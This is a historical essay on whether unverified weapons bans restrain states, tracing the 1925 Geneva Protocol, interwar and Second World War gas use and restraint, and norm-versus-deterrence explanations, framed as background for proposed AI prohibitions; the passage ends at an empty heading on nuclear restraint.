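# Do prohibitions without verification restrain states? Chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and what they imply for AI

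## What an unverified prohibition is, and what the 1925 Geneva Protocol said

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is an agreement in which states promise one another not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. It is barely a page long, is still in force and had 147 parties by June 2025, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a working paper by the arms-control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders (2025). It provides for no inspectors, declarations of stocks or penalties for a breach. The great powers still built up large stocks of gas, but mostly did not use them in the Second World War.

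Why they held back is still in dispute. If the promise restrained them, a rule that nobody can check is sometimes worth having, but the promise may have had no effect if something else held them back. The question has come up again with proposals to prohibit certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), since some of these prohibitions would apply to research and software that no inspector could reliably see.

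### Bans on use, possession and development

Verification means the measures that parties to an agreement use to check compliance, such as declarations, inspections and monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has such measures, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, oversaw the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. An unverified prohibition is an international ban without such measures. The Geneva Protocol is the best-known example. *Geneva Protocol*, a profile of the treaty by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes compliance as voluntary.

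Prohibitions also differ in what they forbid. A use ban, such as the Protocol, forbids a state to use a weapon but leaves it free to own one. A possession ban forbids making or keeping the weapon. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles imposed one on Germany, which could no longer possess, manufacture or import poison gas. A development ban, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, also forbids the work that leads to a weapon.

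The difference matters a great deal when there are no inspectors. A gas attack on a battlefield has witnesses and casualties, and the side with the most reason to complain is the first to know. A stockpile can go unnoticed, and a weapons laboratory may look like any other. Zanders (2025), a book chapter with the same title as the working paper, describes a 1924 report in which experts of the League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War, recognised this problem. They warned that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could study poisons in secret, manufacture them in any of its chemical works and then attack an unprepared population.

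Victims can see when a banned weapon is used, but use is not always easy to prove, and for its first six decades the Protocol had no agreed way to prove it. During the Korean War the communist side accused the United States of bacteriological warfare and then rejected American proposals for an international investigation, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*. The United Nations did not set up a mechanism for its Secretary-General to investigate such charges until 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, in which gas played a large part.

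### From The Hague to Geneva

Before the Geneva Protocol, a group of states at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Their *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applied only in wars between the contracting powers and stopped being binding once a non-contracting power joined the war. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate argued that gas, which nobody had yet tried, might be decisive without causing needless suffering. Britain then also declined because the declaration lacked consensus, but it joined later.

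The declaration did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, German gas shells failed in October 1914 and again against the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops instead released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Germany's legal excuse was that the ban covered projectiles, and this gas came from canisters. Later each side also argued that the other had used gas first.

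Estimates of gas casualties vary widely. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, gives roughly 1.29 million for the whole war and says about 93 per cent survived, which implies some 90,000 deaths. Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, reproduces the historian L. F. Haber's much lower count of 496,000 killed and wounded, which covers only countries with dependable data.

A general ban took almost seven years, and the reasons for the delay explain much about the treaty that resulted. In July 1920 Britain put the question of gas to the League's military commission, whose members were all serving officers. They answered that gas was a cruel weapon, but no crueller than certain others if armies used it only against combatants. They thought that limits on peacetime production would not restrict its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Lord Robert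 Cecil, one of the League's architects, wanted scientists to publish what they discovered about war gases, so that no state could count on a secret advantage and gas would become less attractive to everybody. The League committee that had to find a way of persuading scientists to publish replied that it could not suggest one.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on gas considered the same question for the five main naval powers and reached much the same result. It concluded that research into new gases could not be "prohibited, restricted or supervised", and most members thought limits on manufacture were impracticable too, because several war gases had growing peacetime uses. The subcommittee proposed banning gas only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants, which would have left it lawful against soldiers and ships. The American delegation rejected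 this. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a complete ban on use in war, and the conference adopted it as Article V of a treaty on submarines and noxious gases. The US Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. But France refused to ratify it because of the clauses on submarines, and the treaty never took effect because it needed ratification by every signatory.

In May 1925 the League convened a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, and the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed to prohibit the export of gas for use in war. States without a chemical industry objected that they could not respond in kind to a neighbour that made its own gas. Nobody could find a workable way to distinguish chemicals meant for war from the same chemicals meant for industry, and the Soviet Union did not attend. A military committee wanted to leave the whole matter to a later conference.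 When the Swiss delegate protested at the delay, Burton suggested that the forty-odd delegations present reuse the wording of Article V. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland persuaded them to add bacteriological warfare, which he warned a state could prepare "with absolute secrecy". The delegates signed the protocol on 17 June.

The Protocol's lack of inspectors was almost certainly deliberate. The Geneva conference had no mandate to disarm anyone, and participants in five years of discussions had repeatedly concluded that research, manufacture and trade could not be effectively controlled, which left a ban on use as the remaining option.

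### What the Protocol forbids and what it leaves out

The core of the ICRC's text of the *Protocol* (1925) is one sentence, in which the parties accept the existing prohibition on using gas in war, extend it to bacteriological methods, and "agree to be bound as between themselves". Nearly everything else concerns ratification and recruiting further members. The Protocol does not mention developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons, and it sets out no procedure for complaints. Contemporaries noticed these omissions, and in June 1937, according to Hansard, Sir William Davison asked in the British Parliament whether the great powers were taking any steps towards a treaty "with adequate sanctions". According to NTI, the Protocol has no provisions for verification because it is a rule of warfare and not an arms control agreement.

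The phrase "as between themselves" makes the Protocol a contract among its members. Zanders concludes that a party owed nothing under it to an enemy outside the contract, whether a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent force. He also concludes that if one party used gas against another, the other could lawfully respond with gas.

Many governments spelled this out in reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France did so in 1926, and Britain and the Soviet Union made similar declarations. Britain's reservation released it from the Protocol towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect the prohibition. Because the reservation covered allies, a breach by one member of a coalition could free Britain to use gas against the others.

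In practice, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first against other parties. A state that filled its depots with mustard gas in the 1930s broke no rule of the Protocol, and it could plausibly say that it needed the gas to retaliate. This partly explains why the arsenals existed, but not why they went mostly unused.

### Who had joined by 1939

The Protocol entered into force generally on 8 February 1928. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, France joined in May 1926, Italy and the Soviet Union in April 1928, Germany in April 1929 and the United Kingdom in April 1930. The British government's list of June 1937 names 41 parties and seven states that had signed but not ratified: Brazil, Czechoslovakia, El Salvador, Japan, Nicaragua, the United States and Uruguay. Czechoslovakia ratified in 1938.

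The United States stayed out of the Protocol for decades even though it had pushed for the ban in both 1922 and 1925. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported in favour of the Protocol in 1926, but opponents lobbied hard against it and the full Senate did not vote on it. President Truman withdrew it from the Senate after the Second World War. Japan ratified in 1970 and the United States in 1975.

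When war came in Europe, therefore, the Protocol limited how Britain, France and Germany could legally use gas against one another, but it did not bind the United States or Japan at all.

### Three explanations that predict the same thing

Scholars have offered three main explanations for the restraint. The first is that states had come to share a norm that decent armies do not use gas. This norm was perhaps strong enough to count as a taboo, so that breaking it would bring shame as well as practical harm. The second is deterrence, meaning that governments held back because they expected the enemy to retaliate with gas. The third is that gas gave its user too little military advantage to be worth the trouble.

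The last of these deserves more weight than it sometimes gets. Mattox lists the practical objections to gas. The wind can shift and blow it back on the side that released it, protective equipment makes it less effective, and it is dangerous to handle and awkward to supply. Great powers may have decided that gas was not worth the trouble, and then claimed moral credit for not using it.

Suppose two states at war both have gas and are both parties to the Protocol, and neither uses gas. This outcome is about equally likely under all three explanations, so it is not evidence for one over another. Observing more wars of the same type would not show whether the states were obeying the Protocol or would have refrained without it.

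The explanations are also hard to separate. Price and Tannenwald, who argue for the importance of norms in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), observe that most accounts of the Second World War give weight to the armed forces' poor preparation for gas warfare. They trace much of that unreadiness to legal and moral opposition, which had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. If they are right, a general who dismissed gas as impractical in 1940 may have been describing an effect of the norm. They also ask why the fear of retaliation deterred gas attacks so much more effectively than incendiary raids on cities, which were horrifying too. They answer that decades of condemnation had set gas apart as a threshold that leaders dreaded to cross.

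People have long suspected that states ban only weapons they have no use for. If so, a lack of interest in gas would explain both the treaty and the restraint. The Washington subcommittee's position is some evidence against this, because it wanted to keep gas available against troops and ships, which suggests its members thought gas was useful. But they were a few advisers writing in 1922, when masks and tactics were still changing, and their opinion cannot establish what commanders believed in 1940.

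The Protocol's terms make it even harder to separate the effect of the treaty from that of deterrence. A British government that kept gas, threatened to retaliate with it and never used it first was complying with the treaty and practising deterrence at the same time. Distinguishing the two requires cases where they predict different behaviour, such as an enemy who could not reply in kind or a battle in which gas would clearly have helped, or papers in which leaders privately gave their reasons. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Protocol, so a legal duty under it cannot explain any restraint they showed toward each other in their war, though an unwritten norm might.

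## Poison gas from 1925 to 1945: stocks, uses and recorded decisions

States that had joined the Geneva Protocol soon broke it in places where few Europeans were watching. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *The history of chemical warfare*, Italy bombed Libya in 1928 with mustard gas, an oily liquid that burns skin, eyes and lungs. Soviet aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs in Xinjiang, in western China, in 1934. Italy then used gas on a much larger scale in Ethiopia, as did Japan in China.

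### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, though Ethiopia had joined only two weeks earlier, and apparently neither had attached a reservation (Grip and Hart 2009, *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*). The Italians planned to use gas from the start. Mussolini took personal responsibility for it, and his forces prepared Eritrea and Somalia to store mustard gas until the right moment (Carnevale 2023, *Proteste inascoltate*). That moment came in December, when an Ethiopian counter-offensive cut some of the Italian supply lines.

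The fullest account of gas in this period is *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In Ethiopia, Italian aircraft used tear gas first and mustard bombs within days. The bombs worked poorly. SIPRI reports that they contaminated the ground for only 10 or 20 metres around and left visible fragments, which Ethiopian soldiers learned to avoid. From January 1936 the Italians sprayed liquid mustard from tanks fitted to aircraft flying in groups. The spray left no fragments and covered too wide an area for soldiers to run out of. Most Ethiopian soldiers wore sandals or went barefoot, and none had protective clothing. By March several ambulance units were each treating a hundred or more gas cases a day.

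The Italians sprayed the hillsides beside their advancing columns so that they had less need to guard them, and sprayed retreating armies to stop them from re-forming. They also attacked Korem, a town at the centre of Ethiopia's northern communications, on four successive days in April, injuring many civilians.

Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. SIPRI repeats a Soviet estimate that Italy brought in about 700 tons of gas, which caused 15,000 of some 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands. An American intelligence bulletin put the number of mustard bombs at 4,336. SIPRI judges that gas probably shortened the war without changing who won it, while Grip and Hart say it played an important part in turning the fighting in Italy's favour.

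Ethiopia protested to the League from 30 December 1935, and foreign doctors working with the Red Cross described the wounds. Italy first denied the allegations, then argued that the Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for other war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of mutilating prisoners and firing expanding bullets. Both armies did commit atrocities, but the Protocol contains no such exception, and Italy had prepared its gas before the crimes it claimed to be avenging. The League had imposed sanctions over the invasion, but nothing it did stopped the spraying. Grip and Hart point out that it took decisions by consensus, and that Britain and France, its strongest members, saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. As HistoryNet observes, Ethiopia had neither the science nor the aircraft to retaliate with gas, and the Italians knew this.

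Italy annexed Ethiopia in May 1936 and kept using gas against the resistance. In April 1939, according to il manifesto, a chemical platoon set off containers of mustard gas at the mouth of a cave where partisans were holding out. The Italian government did not officially admit to gas warfare in Ethiopia until 1996.

### Japan in China, 1937–45

Japan had not ratified the Protocol, so its use of gas in China broke an international norm but not the treaty. Its army had been making gas in secret since 1929 on an island in Hiroshima prefecture, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. A post-war American survey listed gas incidents reported in China from July 1937 to May 1945. The Chinese government claimed 889 incidents before 1939 alone.

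Most of the gas that Japanese sources describe was an irritant, diphenylcyanoarsine, which soldiers released as smoke from candles and shells. SIPRI quotes praise for its results from army training pamphlets. In one battle in July 1938, a division lit 6,000 to 7,000 smoke candles along 5 kilometres of front and advanced about 3 kilometres behind the cloud. Under interrogation after the war, Japanese officers admitted using irritants, which they thought were lawful because the harm was not permanent, but denied using anything deadlier. SIPRI doubts their denial because they were facing war crimes trials and many independent reports contradict it. At Ichang on the Yangtze in October 1941, Japanese artillery and aircraft hit attacking Chinese troops with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent. Laboratory tests of samples and shell fragments identified the mixture. The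 gas reportedly caused 1,600 casualties, including 600 deaths. According to another account, soldiers pumped gas into tunnels around a village in Hopei province in May 1942, killing some 800 people sheltering there.

Who authorised this is less clear. SIPRI, relying on American interrogations, attributes the decision to the Army General Staff. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) reports that in July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the commander in southern China use gas. In July 1941, when the army moved into southern French Indochina, the chief of staff expressly forbade its use. The account presents fear that Western powers would retaliate with gas as the presumed reason for the difference, but cites no document that confirms it.

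China complained to the League about Japan's gas attacks in October 1937, with evidence from the Red Cross and the League's own health organisation, and again ten months later. The attacks continued. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan persisted, the United States would retaliate in kind, as though Japan had attacked Americans. The attacks still continued, and in June 1944 two American officers inspected gas casualties near Hengyang. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) notes that the Allies knew what Japan was doing and decided against retaliation. No court punished anyone for the attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII* summarised the findings of the historian Yuki Tanaka, who accused the American government of covering up the evidence. Tanaka suggested that it wanted to learn from Japanese work on germ weapons,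 but this was speculation.

### Pledges and stocks in Europe

In September 1939 Germany and Britain both declared that they would abide by the Protocol. Hitler had told the Reichstag on the first day of the war that whoever fought with poison gas would have it used against them. SIPRI concludes that at the end of 1939 each of the main belligerents suspected its enemies of being ready to start gas warfare, but that none of them was ready to do so.

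In mid-1940 Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas and the United States had about 640. The arsenals then grew quickly. SIPRI's figures for the whole war are roughly 135,000 tons of war gases for the United States, 70,000 for Germany, 35,000 for Britain and 7,500 for Japan. These are weights of chemical, some of which never went into a shell or bomb. No Soviet figure is available, though German intelligence believed that Soviet factories were producing at least 8,000 tons a month. Von Hippel (2022) gives half a million tons of chemical weapons for the two sides together, five times what armies had fired in the First World War. That total may be higher partly because it includes the weight of the munitions.

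Germany also had nerve agents, which its enemies lacked. These chemicals kill by disabling the nervous system and were far more lethal than any gas of the First World War. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at I. G. Farben, made the first one, later called tabun, in December 1936 while looking for insecticides. Two years later he made sarin, which was ten times as toxic. The tabun factory began operating in 1942.

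### Britain's plan to use gas first

On 15 June 1940, days after the evacuation from Dunkirk, the head of the British army, General Sir John Dill, proposed that Britain spray gas on a German invasion force whether or not the Germans had used gas. He argued that men crowded on a beach would be a splendid target and that a country fighting for its existence should use whatever worked. The Director of Home Defence objected that Britain would give up the moral advantage of keeping its pledges in exchange for "a minor tactical surprise", and that retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. Dill's subordinate, Major General Henderson, wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. The Scottish newspaper The Herald later published extracts from the secret files.

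Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, sided with Dill. On 30 June he wrote that there was no need to wait for the enemy to use gas first, and asked for everything to be at the highest readiness. The Royal Air Force set aside twelve squadrons, from the north of Scotland to Kent, with spray tanks for dropping mustard gas on the beaches. The invasion never came, so nobody can know whether the cabinet would have ordered the use of gas.

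Churchill seems to have taken a different view of gas against civilians. In a minute of 28 September, quoted in the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940), he asked for a study of retaliation against the German population on the largest possible scale, but added that "we should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The two minutes are compatible if he regarded using gas on a British beach as self-defence but thought only a German gas attack could justify using it on a German city.

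### Threats, an accident and false alarms

In the spring of 1942 Stalin warned Churchill that Germany might use gas on the eastern front. Churchill answered in a broadcast on 10 May that Britain would not use "this odious weapon" first. He said it would treat an unprovoked gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself, and would carry gas warfare far and wide against military objectives in Germany. John Ellis van Courtland Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* quotes a version from an Allied staff paper in which the targets are Germany's "towns and cities". Berlin replied that Churchill was planning to start gas warfare and that German industry was much better equipped for it.

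Britain repeated the warning in April 1943. According to a State Department note, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (Dunn, 1943), Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in adding to it at that point. But in June he issued his own warning, promising that the United States would never use gas first and would retaliate fully if any Axis power did.

To be able to retaliate, the Allies had to keep gas near the front, which was dangerous. On 2 December 1943 German bombers raided the port of Bari, in southern Italy, and fire spread to the American cargo ship *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The ship exploded, and mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water where sailors were swimming. Von Hippel reports that the gas injured at least 617 servicemen and merchant seamen, 83 of whom died, and killed an unknown number of civilians. Because the cargo was secret, doctors did not know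 what they were treating, and they wrapped men in blankets while the mustard was still soaking into their skin. The Allied commander, General Eisenhower, censored the story with the approval of Roosevelt and the British War Cabinet. When it leaked, the Allied chiefs said that their policy was still not to use gas first, and that carrying it had been a calculated risk.

SIPRI recounts three incidents that one side could have taken for a gas attack but that, like Bari, did not start a gas war. In September 1939 mustard gas burned German engineers who were clearing a bridge at Jaslo in Poland, and one or two died. Germany used the incident as propaganda, but three investigators who flew to the scene concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered it. After a British raid on Kassel in October 1943 killed more than 5,000 people, many bodies had turned such strange colours that German officials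 suspected gas and began preparing to retaliate. Post-mortems showed that the cause was carbon monoxide from the fires. When a German shell hit an Allied gas dump at Anzio in Italy, the Allied commander reportedly warned his German opponent that the cloud drifting towards him was an accident.

The belligerents had to investigate such events themselves, and in these cases it was enough to rely on their own doctors and chemists or to take an enemy's word.

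According to a Soviet account, German troops in the Crimea in May 1942 sealed the exits of the Ajim-Ushkai quarries, where soldiers and civilians had taken refuge, and pumped in poison gas. The account mentions five mass graves with more than 3,000 bodies. General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, wrote after the war that orders specifically forbade the use of gas in such places. If the Soviet account is right, the usual statement that Germany never used gas in battle needs an exception.

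### Hitler, Speer and Ambros, May 1943

The best-known German discussion of gas took place at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia on 15 May 1943, about three months after the defeat at Stalingrad. The main source is the testimony that Otto Ambros, who attended, later gave before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. Ambros was an I. G. Farben chemist and had just become head of the industrial committee for war gases, which was part of the organisation of Albert Speer, the armaments minister.

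Gas was the last item on the agenda and took about an hour. Speer and a colleague described the general situation. Ambros then presented a table of the General Staff's requirements, factory output and stocks. Hitler was disappointed that output of most gases was less than half the requirement. He asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, an ingredient of mustard gas, could probably make more of it than Germany. Hitler accepted this but said that Germany had a special gas, tabun, and "in this we have a monopoly".

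Ambros contradicted him, saying he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad, because publications had described it as early as 1902 and sarin had appeared in patents. He added that if Germany used these gases, other countries would very soon be able to copy them and make them in much larger quantities.

The first claim was false. The Allies had no tabun and did not know it existed until they captured stocks of it in April 1945. Accounts differ on whether Ambros knew he was wrong. The chemist Frank Dinan, whose argument appears in HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. The patent was secret, and Dinan reasons that Ambros must have known this because he was on the company's board. Von Hippel allows for an honest mistake. American journals had stopped publishing on certain insecticides because censors were hiding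 DDT, but German experts took this as a sign that the Americans had also found nerve agents. That belief was widespread in Germany, which makes an honest mistake quite plausible. Nobody ever tested the prediction that the Allies would catch up quickly.

The meeting probably mattered less than the story suggests. Ambros said he had the impression that people around Hitler wanted to use gas, but not that Hitler himself did. Those present also discussed an army proposal to expand tabun production. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal heard that the expansion was to go ahead, but that the proposal was withdrawn a few months later. The testimony does not show that Hitler decided to use gas and then changed his mind.

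Both main witnesses also had strong reasons to present themselves as the men who prevented gas warfare. Ambros was a defendant, answering friendly questions from his own lawyer. According to the judgment of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, I. G. Farben had an estimated 90 per cent of Germany's poison gas capacity by the end of 1942. Ambros had built that capacity, so he had much to gain by showing that he had argued against using it. The judges partly accepted his account, writing that he "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler", but they still convicted him over slave labour.

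Speer was in a similar position at his own earlier trial, where he testified that he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories and urged Hitler not to start gas warfare. Both he and Ambros named Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann as the advocates of gas, though Ambros admitted that he had never met any of them. Ley and Goebbels were dead and Bormann had vanished, so none could give another version.

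Speer also wrote in his memoirs that Hitler hinted during a conference in the autumn of 1944 that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and speculated that the Western powers would tolerate it. No one agreed, and he dropped the subject. Goebbels demanded nerve agents against Britain after the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Historians have not settled what Hitler wanted by then. SIPRI reports some evidence that he authorised the use of gas in the last months of the war, and other accounts that he refused it to the end.

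British intelligence could only guess at these discussions. In a paper written after the Normandy landings, the Joint Intelligence Committee found no convincing sign that Germany meant to use gas, and thought that Allied air superiority and the likely defection of Germany's poorly protected allies would deter it. The committee thought Hitler might still use gas if he faced disaster, particularly if he had a new gas, but it did not know that he already had one.

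### Churchill's request, July 1944

By then Churchill was thinking of using gas himself. German V-1 flying bombs had been falling on London since June, and the government expected the larger V-2 rocket to follow. According to *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* (Jones and Lewis, 1987), intelligence estimated that the V-2's warhead weighed three to seven tons, though it actually weighed one, and officials feared up to 4,000 civilian casualties from each missile. Churchill also worried that the Allied armies might remain confined near the Normandy beaches.

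On 6 July 1944 Churchill sent a minute to General Hastings Ismay, his link with the chiefs of staff, asking for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether Britain would gain from using gas, mainly mustard. He would use it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed morality as a question of fashion, arguing that everyone had used gas in the last war and everyone now bombed cities. He wrote that only fear of retaliation had kept Germany from gassing the Normandy beaches, and that Britain could now deliver 20 tons for every ton it received. If German rockets did serious damage, he might ask the chiefs to support him in drenching the cities of the Ruhr and many others with gas.

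That would have been first use, whatever Churchill called it. Rockets with explosive warheads did not break the ban on gas, so Britain's reservation did not permit a gas attack in reply.

On 18 July he raised a milder version at the committee on the V-weapons, suggesting that Britain threaten gas in order to deter the rocket attacks. R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, was there and recalled that several people spoke firmly against it and nobody spoke for it. A week later Churchill demanded his report within three days. (The Press' *Germ warfare plan in 1944*, a newspaper summary of Roger Parkinson's history of the War Cabinet, dates the planners' report to 16 July, which is hard to square with this.)

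The Joint Planning Staff, the officers who prepared studies for the chiefs, examined the means seriously. Their papers included a list of about sixty German cities, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate about 900 square miles. But the planners advised against using it. According to The Press, they reasoned that gas would bring a tactical advantage at first but would then restrict the Allied armies, who would have to cross the contaminated ground. They also thought public morale might suffer if Germany retaliated against England. Ismay passed on the chiefs' view that starting chemical or biological warfare would not have a decisive effect on the result or length of the war. The plan therefore failed Churchill's second condition, and in July 1944 it clearly did not meet the first.

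The planners also looked at anthrax, which Churchill had not asked about, and found that no bombs would be ready in time.

Churchill reluctantly gave way on 29 July. He wrote that he was not convinced but could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time", and he wanted the matter brought up again if things got worse. The planners' surviving reasons are military, apart from the concern about morale. Churchill's mention of parsons suggests that he had also met moral objections, or expected them, but not how much they influenced the officers. Schmidt takes the British preparations as evidence of how close the Allies came to chemical warfare, and argues that they would have begun it if the military situation had required it. The minute supports that view of Churchill. It is harder to tell what his advisers would have done, because they never faced a situation in which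 gas was clearly likely to help.

### The gas chambers

While Germany withheld gas from the battlefield, it murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas on an enormous scale. The killers used Zyklon B and carbon monoxide from engine exhausts. Zyklon B was an insecticide that released hydrogen cyanide, which armies had also developed as a war gas. A firm partly owned by I. G. Farben delivered at least 19,653 kilograms of Zyklon B to Auschwitz in 1942 and 1943.

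On 16 September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small body that the main Zionist organisations disowned, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to treat the gassing of Jews as gas warfare. Its letter cited Roosevelt's promise to retaliate if the Axis used gas against Allied civilians, and requested a warning that the United States would retaliate in kind unless the gassing stopped. Staff officers drafted a reply explaining that the Germans would carry on regardless, and that gas warfare would then kill many more people. The chiefs sent a shorter one, which said that from a military point of view the proposal did not "come within their cognizance". Moon accepts that the proposal was militarily unpersuasive but argues that the deeper reason for the refusal was that the pledges existed to hold a military coalition together, and the Jews of occupied Europe had no government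 in it.

The rule covered much less than its language of civilisation and humanity implied. In practice, it did not protect people whom a government already held captive. The judges in the I. G. Farben case apparently took this for granted when they remarked in their judgment that, as far as anyone knew, poison gas "was never used in World War II".

The camps also show that Hitler's government had no general aversion to killing people with gas, so the reasons for its restraint must be specific to the battlefield. This rules out the popular explanation that Hitler had a horror of gas because mustard gas had temporarily blinded him in 1918, though he may well have disliked it as a weapon. The norm may have applied only on the battlefield, as may the fear of retaliation and the doubts about whether gas worked, since prisoners locked in a chamber had neither weapons nor masks.

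The table lists the main cases, including the Pacific war, in which the United States chose not to use gas on Japanese forces.

| Case | Who had gas | Could the other side reply in kind? | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | No | Italy, extensively |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | Japan; China had little or none | Barely | Japan, extensively; one Japanese report of Chinese gas shells in 1938 |
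| Germany and Poland, 1939 | Germany; Poland had some mustard gas | To a small extent | No general use; Polish mustard gas at Jaslo, and unconfirmed reports of German bombs on Warsaw |
| Germany and Britain, 1940–45 | Both | Yes | Neither |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Both | Yes | No general use; Soviet account of a German gas attack in the Crimean quarries |
| Germany and the Western Allies in Italy and France, 1943–45 | Both | Yes | Neither; accidental release at Bari |
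| Japan and the United States, 1941–45 | Both | The United States could; Japan had very limited means | No general use; a few small Japanese attacks, apparently without orders from above |
| Germany and the prisoners in its camps | Germany | No | Germany, for mass murder |

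## The case that norms restrain states: the chemical and nuclear taboos

Between 1935 and 1945 armies used gas freely, but almost only against people who could not retaliate in kind, which looks like deterrence. Price and Tannenwald agree that governments feared retaliation, but they think the fear itself needs explaining and that there would have been more gas warfare without the norm against it. They make the same claim about nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since August 1945.

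### How a weapon becomes unusable

The process starts when governments put a weapon in a category of its own. With gas this happened partly by accident. Price and Tannenwald think the delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban gas shells largely because the ban did not seem to matter much. But it later allowed diplomats to present each new ban as a restatement of existing law. Delegates at the Geneva conference of 1925 did not believe they had the authority to create a new rule against gas, so they probably would not have produced the Geneva Protocol without the earlier texts.

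The chemical industry also unintentionally helped create the taboo. After the First World War, American and British manufacturers spread lurid accounts of what gas would do in the next war because they wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did the same to avoid being closed. Opponents of gas repeated these accounts. By 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was dismissing the public's dread as hysteria and propaganda, but it was already established. The dread was out of proportion to the danger, since troops can protect themselves against gas better than against most weapons.

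Once a weapon has this reputation, armed forces tend to leave it out of their ordinary plans and training, so commanders have little reason to ask for it. A leader who wants it anyway has to justify the choice to allies, voters and officials in a way that isn't required for artillery. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls this the burden of proof and uses it to gauge a norm's strength.

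The longer a weapon goes unused, the more a state stands to lose by being the first to use it. In September 1964 President Johnson said that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another". The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling emphasized this remark in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). He read Johnson as treating those years as an investment that a single nuclear attack would have thrown away.

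Price and Tannenwald also look for evidence of the norm in what people felt able to say about gas. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would force Americans to stab and shell "the next savage race" they fought instead of blinding them for an hour with gas. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, did not argue that gas was humane. It admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and then claimed self-defence. Price and Tannenwald take this difference as a sign that the norm had strengthened. The evidence is modest, because a government can pay lip service to a rule while breaking it, as Iraq did.

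They also have an explanation for the breaches. The ban developed among European states as a mark of civilised conduct, and governments felt less bound by it when fighting people they did not regard as civilised. Italy said outright that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. But deterrence explains the attack on Ethiopia equally well.

### Why gas and not fire

Deterrence theory does not explain why a government considers some kinds of retaliation unacceptable but tolerates others. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany burned each other's cities but did not gas them, although both could have. States also used submarines to attack merchant ships despite the risk of reprisals. Price and Tannenwald point out that every army in the First World War would have gained if all of them had given up machine guns, but mutual fear produced no such agreement. They argue that states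 held back from using gas because, unlike fire, it was already a condemned weapon.

This is a good argument that deterrence depends on a prior distinction between weapons, but it is less clear that the distinction has to be moral. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling observes that "no gas" is simple and unambiguous, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Two enemies can both recognise "none" without discussing it. Bombing had no such obvious limit, because the air forces were already attacking factories and docks surrounded by houses. Schelling thinks the Geneva Protocol explains little by itself. In his view, it gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and the threat of reciprocal use enforced it. If that is right, an unverified prohibition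 can be useful even to governments that feel no shame about breaking it.

The British papers fit both accounts. The objections to Dill's plan in 1940 were both moral and military, and Churchill's complaint about the parsons in 1944 suggests that if the norm restrained him at all, it did so through other people. Tannenwald allows for this, since a norm can work instrumentally, because leaders expect others to penalize them for breaking it, or substantively, because the leaders themselves think the act is wrong.

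### Nuclear restraint without a written rule

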